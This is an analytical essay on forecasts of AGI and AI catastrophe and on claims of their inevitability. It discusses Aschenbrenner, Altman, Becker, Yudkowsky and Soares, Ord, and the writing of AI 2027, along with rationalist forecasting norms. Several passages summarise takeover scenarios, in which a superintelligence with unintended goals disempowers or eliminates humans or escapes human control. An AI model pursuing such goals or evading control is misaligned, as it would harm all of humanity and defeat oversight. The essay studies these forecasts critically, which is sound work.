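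Aschenbrenner comes closer to an inevitability claim when he writes about the race with China. He rejects a pause because he thinks an authoritarian rival would get to AGI first. His last chapter begins with the physicist James Chadwick's memory of realizing in 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable", since some country was bound to build one. But Aschenbrenner treats the outcome of the race as open, and his essays are mostly advice on how America can win it without a catastrophe.

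Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported a heated argument about it on social media. The essay begins: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, so the metaphor implies that nobody can now stop the process. The rest of the essay is more cautious. Altman writes that AI will "likely" produce new insights in 2026 and that robots "may" do tasks in the real world in 2027. He calls using AI to help with AI research only a "larval version" of AI that improves itself. He says a good outcome depends on solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want, and then on sharing superintelligence widely. He ends with a wish that all this will go smoothly.

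Altman leaves society to decide the limits on how people may use superintelligence, but he doesn't discuss whether society might decide not to build it. His essay therefore treats the arrival of superintelligence as close to inevitable and its benefits as something to hope and work for.

Rationalists as a group didn't accept this picture. *Thanks For the Memos*, a reply that circulated on the rationalists' forums, accuses Altman of reassuring readers when the default is "very clearly" for things to go badly. It is at least as confident as the essay it attacks, but its forecast is conditional, since people could still change course.

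### The critics' case

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025) about the futures that technology billionaires and their favourite thinkers imagine. He summarised the argument in a Truthdig interview, *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*. He argues that although people don't choose which scientific truths they discover, they do choose which technologies to build with them. "There is no inevitable future of technology," he said, and he considers both the inevitable utopia and the inevitable apocalypse to be just stories.

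Becker thinks billionaires like these stories because they make the world seem simple and cast the teller as humanity's saviour. He traces them to science fiction and to Christian movements that expected the end of the world. He also blames "engineer's disease", the belief that someone who can solve hard technical problems must be an expert on everything else. His favourite example is Elon Musk's plan to have a million people on Mars by 2050. Even with 100 people in each rocket, more than ten times the largest crew ever launched, that would take 10,000 flights. Becker doesn't rule out people living on Mars one day, but he says that it might never happen and that nothing makes it inevitable.

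That is a sensible standard, but he doesn't always keep to it. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as saying that this future, or set of futures, "doesn't work", which is itself a confident prediction. He explains why billionaires find a story attractive, but that can't show the story is false. He also groups very different people together. Truthdig's introduction to the interview describes Yudkowsky as a cheerleader for AGI, although he has spent years trying to persuade people not to build it.

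The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group these people together under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in different ways, to technology that will transform human beings, create superhuman intelligence or spread life through space. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority. The acronym was already in public use when Gebru and Torres set out their full argument in a 2024 paper. They argue that the movements share members, money and a history that goes back to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Andreessen embraced the label and for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, according to Truthdig's *The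 Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

Gebru's research institute presents the paper as explaining how AGI became a dominant goal of AI research. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* notes that company heads promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now", and that Altman has put the price at seven trillion dollars. If AGI became a goal because particular people wanted and funded it, then it isn't simply the next step in the development of computers, and other people could choose different goals. This is the most useful part of Gebru and Torres's argument and doesn't depend on the link with eugenics. The acronym explains why people who disagree about almost everything else all expect AI to decide humanity's future, but it is much less useful for working out which of them think people can stop it.

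Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in academic papers on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, kept 110 papers after checking the abstracts, and dropped another 29 on closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81. They recorded how each paper defined AI and handled time and probability, and which economic, material and political conditions it discussed.

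Many of the papers described AI as a competitor to human beings, and calculations of dates and probabilities were very common. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for instance, argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the authors discussed the chips, money, ownership or politics on which AI depends. The authors treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues call this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

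They explain how this happens using an idea from another scholar, Nordmann. A writer asks what would follow if something happened, such as AI escaping human control, and soon discusses the consequences as though it had already happened. Readers can treat a careful conditional forecast the same way.

The review is weaker evidence about rationalists and techno-optimists than about academics, because Bareis and colleagues deliberately left out blogs and forums. They also use words such as "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether a habit appeared in 30 papers or 60. Their most striking finding doesn't apply to the best-known forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* has a supplement on the supply of computing power, and its plot centres on a rivalry with China. Aschenbrenner gave a whole chapter to data centres and electricity.

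Bareis and colleagues also wrongly describe Andreessen as coming from the longtermist movement and as helping to move worries about existential risk to the centre of American policy. He is a political opponent of the people who warn about AI catastrophe, and in his manifesto he lists "existential risk" first among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

### How a prediction can help bring itself about

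The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote on simultaneous discovery, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, customers rush to take out their money, and the bank fails. The prediction was false at first but came true because people believed it.

A prediction of AGI could work similarly. Investors who expect AGI soon pay for more computing power. Ambitious engineers join the companies that seem likely to build it. If a government expects a rival to build AGI first, it supports its own industry, and the rival does the same in response. Aschenbrenner offered investors a fund, told engineers that they were living through history, and urged the American government to take AGI as seriously as a weapon.

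This makes forecasts harder to judge. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 if investors spend modestly and a 40% chance if they spend heavily. Suppose also that they will spend heavily only if they think the chance is at least 25%. A forecaster who persuades them that the chance is 40% will have given the correct odds, and so will one who persuades them that it is 10%. Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether the forecaster had predicted the boom in spending or helped to cause it.

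The belief that an atomic bomb was inevitable helped bring it about. Aschenbrenner notes that Chadwick wrote the British report of 1941 on the bomb's inevitability, which finally spurred the Americans into the Manhattan Project. Germany, the country the Allies feared most, never came close to building a bomb. Another country might well have built one later, but nobody can know when, or whether it would have done so without the American example.

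Warnings can also prevent what they predict, as when news of an epidemic persuades people to get vaccinated. A warning that AGI is coming soon and is dangerous may make people want to slow its development, but those who believe only that it is coming soon may want to invest in it.

### Did the warnings help the AI companies?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) that people who loudly claimed AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He thinks others listened to their prediction but not to their call to slow down. He began a draft the previous summer in response to a tweet by Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023.

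Marcus says the warnings gave AI companies free publicity, helped them get rich on a promise they hadn't kept, and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. When Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wouldn't let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned on the company and made a deal with Altman instead. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable AI in war and that many people will die. He also worries that nobody will listen to the warnings when real AGI arrives.

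Marcus's account is plausible, but his evidence is mostly that one event followed another. He himself writes that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression. A defence secretary could also want AI because soldiers and analysts find it useful, and could object to any supplier that sets conditions.

Timing can't show whether the warnings led to investment in AI, because ChatGPT came before both the best-known warnings and much of the investment. Tegmark's institute published its letter amid the excitement over ChatGPT's release, and investors were watching the same product. Marcus offers no evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. A researcher could check whether investment rose after prominent warnings that didn't coincide with a new model. Investors' memos and officials' briefing papers would be better evidence, if they showed people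 citing the warnings as a reason to spend. It would also help to compare officials who had heard the warnings with similar officials who hadn't.

The researcher would also have to distinguish outside critics from the companies' leaders. Altman had good reason to tell investors that superintelligence was close, whether or not Tegmark agreed.

The case is stronger for the years before AI companies had much to sell. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed embarrassing a critic, but he was describing a decision he had helped make, before there was a popular product to explain the interest.

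Warnings have also pushed governments towards restraint. Bareis and colleagues, who disapprove, point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the statement the phrase came from, helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. If Marcus is right about Washington, the same warnings encouraged competition there while encouraging regulation elsewhere.

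His argument also depends on the warnings having been exaggerated. The more powerful AI really becomes, the more investors and generals will want it without any encouragement from the people who fear it. If those people keep quiet, they avoid advertising the technology, but they also give up the chance to persuade anyone to control it.

### People who expect AGI and want to slow it down

The simplest reply to the charge of inevitability is that a large part of the rationalist community, along with its allies, wants people to slow AI down or stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence. *AI 2027* describes what its authors feared would happen, but it also has an ending in which people slow down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a future its authors recommend, with superintelligence held off until 2040.

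The founders of Mechanize came from a related community. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, where Barnett and Erdil had also worked. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced the new company, Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor. She thought he had joined the other side of a fight that was still undecided.

The AI Futures Project agrees with Mechanize that people can delay the most powerful AI but can't prevent it for ever. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people should hurry, because every year of delay postpones the cures, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues conclude that people should wait more than a decade. The belief that something will happen eventually therefore settles very little about what to do now. A LessWrong essay, *human agency at stake*, similarly grants that automation is inevitable but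 denies that this is what limits human agency.

The charge of inevitability therefore fits Mechanize fully. It fits Altman and Aschenbrenner when they write about the arrival of superintelligence, but not when they write about whether it will go well. It fits the AI Futures Project only on the claim that somebody will build superintelligence one day. It doesn't fit Andreessen, who has other faults, or the people who campaign for a pause.

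Becker also complains about the lack of democratic control, and this complaint applies more widely. Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming, and that the fate of the world rested on them for the next few years. In *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and executives makes the decisive choice by two votes. Both texts leave the future open but give most people no part in choosing it. A forecaster can predict this without approving of it, and in *AI 2027* the concentration of power is a problem even in the better ending. Aschenbrenner seems more comfortable with it. He calls the few hundred "great and honorable people" and worries mainly that there are so few of them.

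## The view from inside that the community breaks its own rules

Some of the most detailed complaints about overconfidence come from rationalists and effective altruists who are themselves worried about AI. They judge their colleagues by the community's own rules, which are stricter for forecasters than the norms of ordinary public debate.

Rationalists expect anyone who makes a prediction to say how likely they think it is. They often begin a blog post with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure the writer is. They bet on their disagreements, as Kulveit did with the AI Futures Project, and say so publicly when they change their minds. When they find an argument convincing, they also try to check how often similar arguments have been right, because clever people have often talked themselves into predictions that failed.

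This last rule leads some of them to keep two probabilities. The "inside view" is what a person believes after working through the details. The "all-things-considered" view also accounts for how similar predictions have fared and what other informed people think. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, gives both in *lukeprog's quick takes*. His inside view since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions close to today's, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all their power. All things considered, he is more agnostic and has not always thought this outcome probable. He thinks he differs from Yudkowsky mainly over how sure anyone can reasonably be about a poorly understood technology in poorly understood future circumstances.

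### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is the strongest challenge to the view that rationalists follow their own rules. They are almost certain that if somebody builds superintelligence, it will kill everyone. According to the critical review *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they find this about as obvious as that a human would lose at chess to Stockfish, a leading chess program.

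They argue that companies grow modern AI systems through training rather than writing them line by line, and so can't simply type in the values they want. A superintelligence would therefore probably end up with strange goals that nobody intended. Almost any such goal would be easier to achieve without humans, who could interfere with its plans and use resources it wanted, and it would be clever enough to get rid of them. Its makers couldn't learn from their first serious failure, because nobody would survive it.

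Critics often ask how anyone can be sure of the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer on the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They argue that anyone who plays against the chess engine Stockfish can predict that it will win, even though predicting its moves would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. They think that the smarter a superintelligence is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

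The chess example shows that people can sometimes predict an outcome better than the steps that lead to it. But they can predict that Stockfish will win because they know it is designed to win, and because chess programs have beaten people in many games. A spectator who knew only that Stockfish was brilliant, and not whether it was designed to win, lose or draw, couldn't predict the result. The comparison with chess provides no evidence that a superintelligence's goals would be fatal to humans, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for that.

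People who can predict an end point can usually predict something about the way there. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, and others can check. If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is right, it should likewise lead to some predictions about AI systems that are still too weak to kill anyone.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, recommends their book to general readers but doesn't accept its thesis. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he complains that they switch between two claims. The first, which he has a lot of sympathy for, is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with techniques like today's. The second is the claim in the title, which isn't limited to such techniques. To get from the first to the second, they need to show that nothing people learn before superintelligence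 arrives will make much difference, even though researchers may by then have spent years working with powerful AI systems and watching them misbehave. Shlegeris says the book contains almost nothing on this point.

The missing step can change the odds a great deal. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of disaster if superintelligence arrives in a world like today's. The reader also sees an even chance that it will arrive only after years of such experience, and thinks this would cut the risk to 40%. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 67.5%, which is terrifying but not close to certainty. Shlegeris would accept the weaker thesis that nobody knows whether humanity will survive and that AI companies are not on course to show that their systems are safe.

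Clara Collier, a rationalist who also worries about AI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have broken the rule about changing one's mind. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she recalls that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to design AI by hand, and argued that its values would warp beyond recognition as it improved itself. Companies now train AI on huge amounts of human writing, but Yudkowsky and Soares still expect it to have alien values, and now give this training as a reason.

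Yudkowsky taught in the Sequences that if one finding would raise a probability estimate, the opposite finding must lower it. Someone might put the risk of disaster at 90% and think AI is equally likely to be designed by hand or trained. If learning that companies will train it would raise their estimate to 95%, learning that programmers will design it by hand must lower the estimate to 85%. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that superintelligence is dangerous however people make it. Collier grants that this would be consistent, but asks why they spend so much of the book on how today's systems work.

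She also objects to the claim that humanity gets only one try. In her view, it depends on AI jumping so quickly from below human level to far above it that researchers can learn nothing from earlier systems, and the book covers this jump in two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his argument doesn't need a sudden jump. He has a point, because even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first system capable of taking over, and nobody can fully rehearse that moment. But with years of warning, researchers would know much more by then, which should move most people away from near-certainty.

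The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, puts the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40%. He debated Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, in the comments on Bensinger's post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger had objected that the book treats today's safety research as insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all of it would be insufficient, even with extra time and help from AI systems close to human level. Another commenter asked why anyone should be confident that it would be enough. If neither side can answer, the sensible conclusion is a probability somewhere in the middle.

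Bensinger thought that whether governments should be able to halt AI development mattered far more than whether the risk was nearer 20%, 50% or certainty. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to put the stronger claim at the centre of their book, so reviewers were right to judge it. MacAskill sees practical harm too. He once tried to win over a donor who was rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety, but the donor equated the field with stopping AI and thought that was a dumb idea. MacAskill guesses that an article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* was a big factor, though this was one conversation and he can't be sure.

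The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligence might well cause human extinction. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he gives two reasons for being less certain. A superintelligence might preserve much of what is valuable in humanity and count as a worthy descendant, and people might be able to design one that is humble and cautious. The second reason holds only if developers can choose an AI's character, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

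### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, who worked on the collider problem with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, has a similar complaint about forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines.

Informed people disagree too much about when advanced AI will arrive for anyone to commit to a narrow range of dates. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" almost certainly no later than 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, put his median date for the automation of all remote work at 2045, although he thinks full automation is inevitable. Anyone who accepts only a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree have almost no chance of being right, yet Ord points out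 that in such disputes the other side is closer to the truth about half the time.

He also found that individual forecasters were less sure than their reputations suggested. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, but in March 2026 the middle 80% of his distribution for AGI ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the distribution by American presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He gave a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

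Ord thinks a single year is a poor way to express a forecast of when AGI will come. He imagines a policymaker who studies Kokotajlo's distribution and concludes that he has no idea when it will come. Ord considers that a better summary than "4 years", which almost everybody would take to mean between three and five. When a reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions, he suggested saying that leading forecasters think AGI will probably come before 2040 and can't rule out that it will come before 2030. Another reader proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do with the test scores of the students they admit. Ord admitted he didn't yet know the best answer.

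A broad forecast can still be badly wrong. Ord notes that within five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. If most informed people make the same mistake, anyone who combines their views will make it too. Broad forecasts can also differ widely. Ord gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, while a commenter who agreed with his thesis gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in that time. These are different milestones, but the two forecasts would also lead to different plans, and humility isn't enough to decide which forecast is better. In July 2026, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

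### Choosing a date to reconsider

A blogger called Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, wanted its members to decide in advance what would change their minds. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), he proposed that if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in mid-2025, rationalists should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a set level.

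Valentine thought the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. Disaster always seemed to be getting closer, like a Shepard tone, which seems to rise for ever without getting any higher. He suspected that some members were projecting pain from early childhood onto AI, and that they reinforced one another's fear by agreeing how terrible everything was. He acknowledged that the danger might be real and that his claim about trauma would be hard to disprove. He offered no evidence that rationalists have had worse childhoods than other people, and even if they have, that wouldn't show that AI is safe. But his proposal to fix a test beforehand doesn't depend on the psychology, because people who do so will find it harder to explain away the result.

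The first commenter to reply objected that he had picked the wrong year. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so few of them expected anything terrible by 2028. Reaching 2028 without AGI would be only weak evidence against short timelines. Suppose believers in short timelines give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then, sceptics give it 5%, and an undecided reader thinks each group equally likely to be right. If AGI hasn't arrived, the reader's credence in the believers should fall from 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. If AI progress has also stopped, it should fall much further, because the believers expect rapid progress along the way.

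Valentine admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today" precisely. He foresaw that if *AI 2027* failed, its supporters could say that the warning had worked, and he asked them to work out beforehand how anyone could tell a successful warning from a wrong forecast. By November 2026 his condition looked unlikely to be met. METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is hard to reconcile with a situation that feels the same as in 2025.

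Zvi Mowshowitz, who warned that month against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, thought it just as clear a mistake to give it no real chance. He wanted plans that would work if it came in 2027 and would not collapse if it didn't. He also thought many forecasters were reacting so strongly to the report because they had reacted too little to earlier evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. Under the community's own rules, forecasters who can predict which way the next piece of evidence will change their estimates should change them before it arrives.

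### How a group becomes too sure

Even careful people can become overconfident as a group. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a selection effect among researchers and forecasters, and the same effect occurs in forums. So if a newcomer finds that most members expect AGI within ten years, that agreement may mainly reflect who joins.

Members may also count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose a reader gives short timelines a 10% chance and then hears five experts endorse them. If the endorsements are independent, and each is twice as likely when short timelines are correct, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, or about 78%. If all five experts got their opinion from the same essay, their endorsements count as only one, and the reader's estimate should rise only to about 18%.

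Prominent members make this worse because others defer to them. Ben Garfinkel wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) after Yudkowsky published an essay called "Death with Dignity". Garfinkel thought it reasonable for people who don't know much about AI to lean on experts they respect. He later became less confident in one of the post's examples, about Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments. He still thought that if many people in the community wrongly believed AI would probably kill everyone soon, the belief could do serious harm.

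People can limit the double counting by reporting what they think before they adjust for other people's views. The commenter who gave a 50% chance of automated AI research within five years did this to avoid what they called "deference cascades". Olle Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician, defends Yudkowsky on similar grounds. Yudkowsky looks overconfident to him, but he thinks others can learn more from Yudkowsky's honest opinion than from a milder one adjusted to fit in. Outsiders, however, may mistake an inside view for a final judgement. If everybody reports their views this way, the community's public statements will sound more extreme than its members' all-things-considered beliefs.

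Confident forecasts also attract attention and can bring status. In *Book Review*, his review of the book, Scott Alexander wrote that moderates and Yudkowsky's institute each sincerely believed their own message and also happened to think it was better for public relations. Moderates want to keep the respect of universities, companies and governments, while Yudkowsky's institute thinks the public wants plain speech. People can therefore gain from sounding cautious as well as bold. None of these writers measured how much such rewards change how strongly anyone believes a forecast.

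Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for these influences. According to the AI Futures Project, he suspected in 2021 that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines, so he discounted their views and put his median for AGI at about 2060. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU, two tests of AI systems' mathematics and general knowledge, and he moved his median to about 2050. The people he had discounted had been closer to the truth on those tests. Selection was a good reason to treat their agreement as weaker evidence, but it didn't show that they were wrong.

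The same history includes an example of the influence Lifland had feared. He shortened his timelines again in mid-2024, and later thought this was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time with people whose timelines were shorter. They may have given him good arguments, or he may just have got used to their dates, but he couldn't fully remember his reasons.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

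Some insiders think the community did more damage by being too calm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford of expecting transformative AI too late and underestimating its danger. His examples were Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate and a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. He compared his position to yelling for everybody on a sinking steamship to get to the lifeboats, while a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. He believed such estimates had controlled which projects got money.

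Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could speed up the world's economic growth tenfold, and when somebody could afford it. She based the amount of computation on several biological comparisons. If training resembled the learning a human does in a lifetime, it would take about 10²⁸ operations with the methods of 2020. If it had to match all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, it would take about 10⁴¹, ten trillion times as much. So her forecast depended heavily on how much weight she gave each comparison.

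In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo said he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the settings to ones he found more plausible, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if people could get 2030 or 2050 equally well from the same method, they should admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people strongly tend to fit models to what they already believe.

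Yudkowsky had asked insiders to prove him wrong, and several tried. In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said that Ord's median timeline in 2017 had been 15 years and that Ord later put the existential risk from AI at 10%. Another had asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for their timelines in 2017, and the eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of the group was 2034, well before Cotra's date, so Yudkowsky's description of Oxford was too simple.

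His charge against Open Philanthropy is harder to settle. Commenters on LessWrong who knew its work said that many of its staff had put the risk above 10%, and that most of its money for AI safety had gone to projects aimed at shorter timelines or greater danger than its published reports implied. Yudkowsky had asked for proof that people with such views controlled funding, and these comments at least partly answer him. But another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would conclude AI was important without seeing that it was dangerous. If other advisers did the same, the public forecasts would have looked less alarming than the advisers' private views.

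Respected forecasters elsewhere expected even slower progress. One commenter pointed out that Cotra's report had predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. The superforecasters had no obvious reason to copy Open Philanthropy's caution, since they were already much more cautious. The commenter offered the simpler explanation that nearly everyone had underestimated AI.

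Yudkowsky said that Cotra would have done better to say "I don't know". He also said he had long told people to stop trading their timelines as if they were astrological signs, and that *AI 2027*'s title had sacrificed credibility for short-term gains. A critic replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they would start in about 2028. The critic thought that if AI capable of destroying humanity came after 2037, these hints would prove worse than Cotra's forecast. Cotra's errors are easier to find because she published her assumptions. Two years later, she publicly moved her dates earlier.

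## The case for stating odds and writing concrete scenarios

Defenders of explicit odds and scenarios with specific dates want every forecast to be as easy to criticise as Cotra's. Their case predates the debate about AI, and part of it goes back to a misunderstanding in Washington in 1951.

### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the planning head, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. The board that approved the sentence had agreed on the wording without noticing that its members disagreed about the danger. When Kent asked the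 other members for their odds, he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The attack never came. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04 and a forecast of 80% would have scored 0.64. One result can't show which official was the better judge, but scores on dozens of estimates could have begun to show it. Nobody can score "serious possibility", and everyone who had signed the estimate could feel afterwards that events had proved them right.

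Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They began with 11 grades of likelihood but settled on five, because their evidence was never good enough to justify 11.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 either way |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 either way |
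| Probably not | 30% | about 10 either way |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 either way |

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the table gave ordinary language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers wanted only the general idea and would miss any finer meaning. Kent admitted this was true but said he deplored it. He gave up hope of printing the table at the back of every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* later reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

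Warnings about AI are full of phrases like "serious risk", and Carlsmith gave numbers for the same reason Kent did. But Kent's experience shows only that numbers make a forecaster's belief clearer to others. They don't make the belief better founded, so this part of the defence doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism.

Kent agreed with them up to a point. He thought analysts often had no evidence for any odds on the most important questions, such as what a secretive government would decide next. He wanted them to call such events "possible", with no adjective, and hoped that readers would then make contingency plans. A critic could say that human extinction from AI belongs in this category, but the word "possible" doesn't help planners decide how much to spend.

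### A forecast in the form of a story

A probability also leaves out how the event would come about, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues try to describe that in their scenarios. Critics often call *AI 2027* science fiction. Kokotajlo answered them in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun. He recalled a workshop at AI Impacts, a think tank where he once worked, where people wrote short pieces about the future. Some invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035, while he started from the present and put dates on events. He said that most fiction writers want to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen.

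His team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and started again. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games and used ideas from the results. Kokotajlo told Sun that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

His distinction depends on what the team intended, which readers can't check. They do know that Alexander rewrote the text to make it gripping and that some details have little research behind them. For example, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election in the story. Kokotajlo said the team had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and picked the best guess. The stronger reason for treating *AI 2027* as a forecast rather than a novel is that it contains dates and quantities that anyone can compare with events. One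 sceptic, Diego Basch, has bet the team $100 that AI won't reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so its writers need a standard other than getting everything right. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. They wrote what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. On the rest, they had to choose something. For example, they forced themselves to specify their fictional AI's goals, although Lifland remembered giving that particular set only a 10% or 20% chance.

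Writers can't follow this rule by choosing the most likely event at every step. Lifland imagined that each month has a 3% chance of bringing some extraordinary event. A story that always picks the most likely kind of month would contain no surprises, even though the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises. He also understood why authors hold back, because each surprise is very unlikely on its own and gives critics something to mock.

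Kokotajlo accepts that the chance of events following the story exactly is "extremely small", but he expects them to resemble it broadly. That claim is reasonable for this kind of forecast but vague, because he doesn't say how close the resemblance has to be.

### What the authors found by writing it down

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on luck, because a pause of a few months happens to be enough for the fictional company to make its AI safe. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had wanted a good ending that would still work if safety took much longer. They tried for some time but couldn't write one they found realistic, because a long pause needed rival countries to behave in ways they didn't believe those countries would.

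Someone who argues in general terms that the world should slow down until AI is safe can easily miss this problem, but someone writing a scenario has to decide what China does in the fourth month of the pause, and why. The failure might reflect the limited imagination of a few Americans more than it reflects geopolitics. But Lifland could name the assumption that caused it, so anyone who finds a long pause more realistic knows which part of the story to rewrite.

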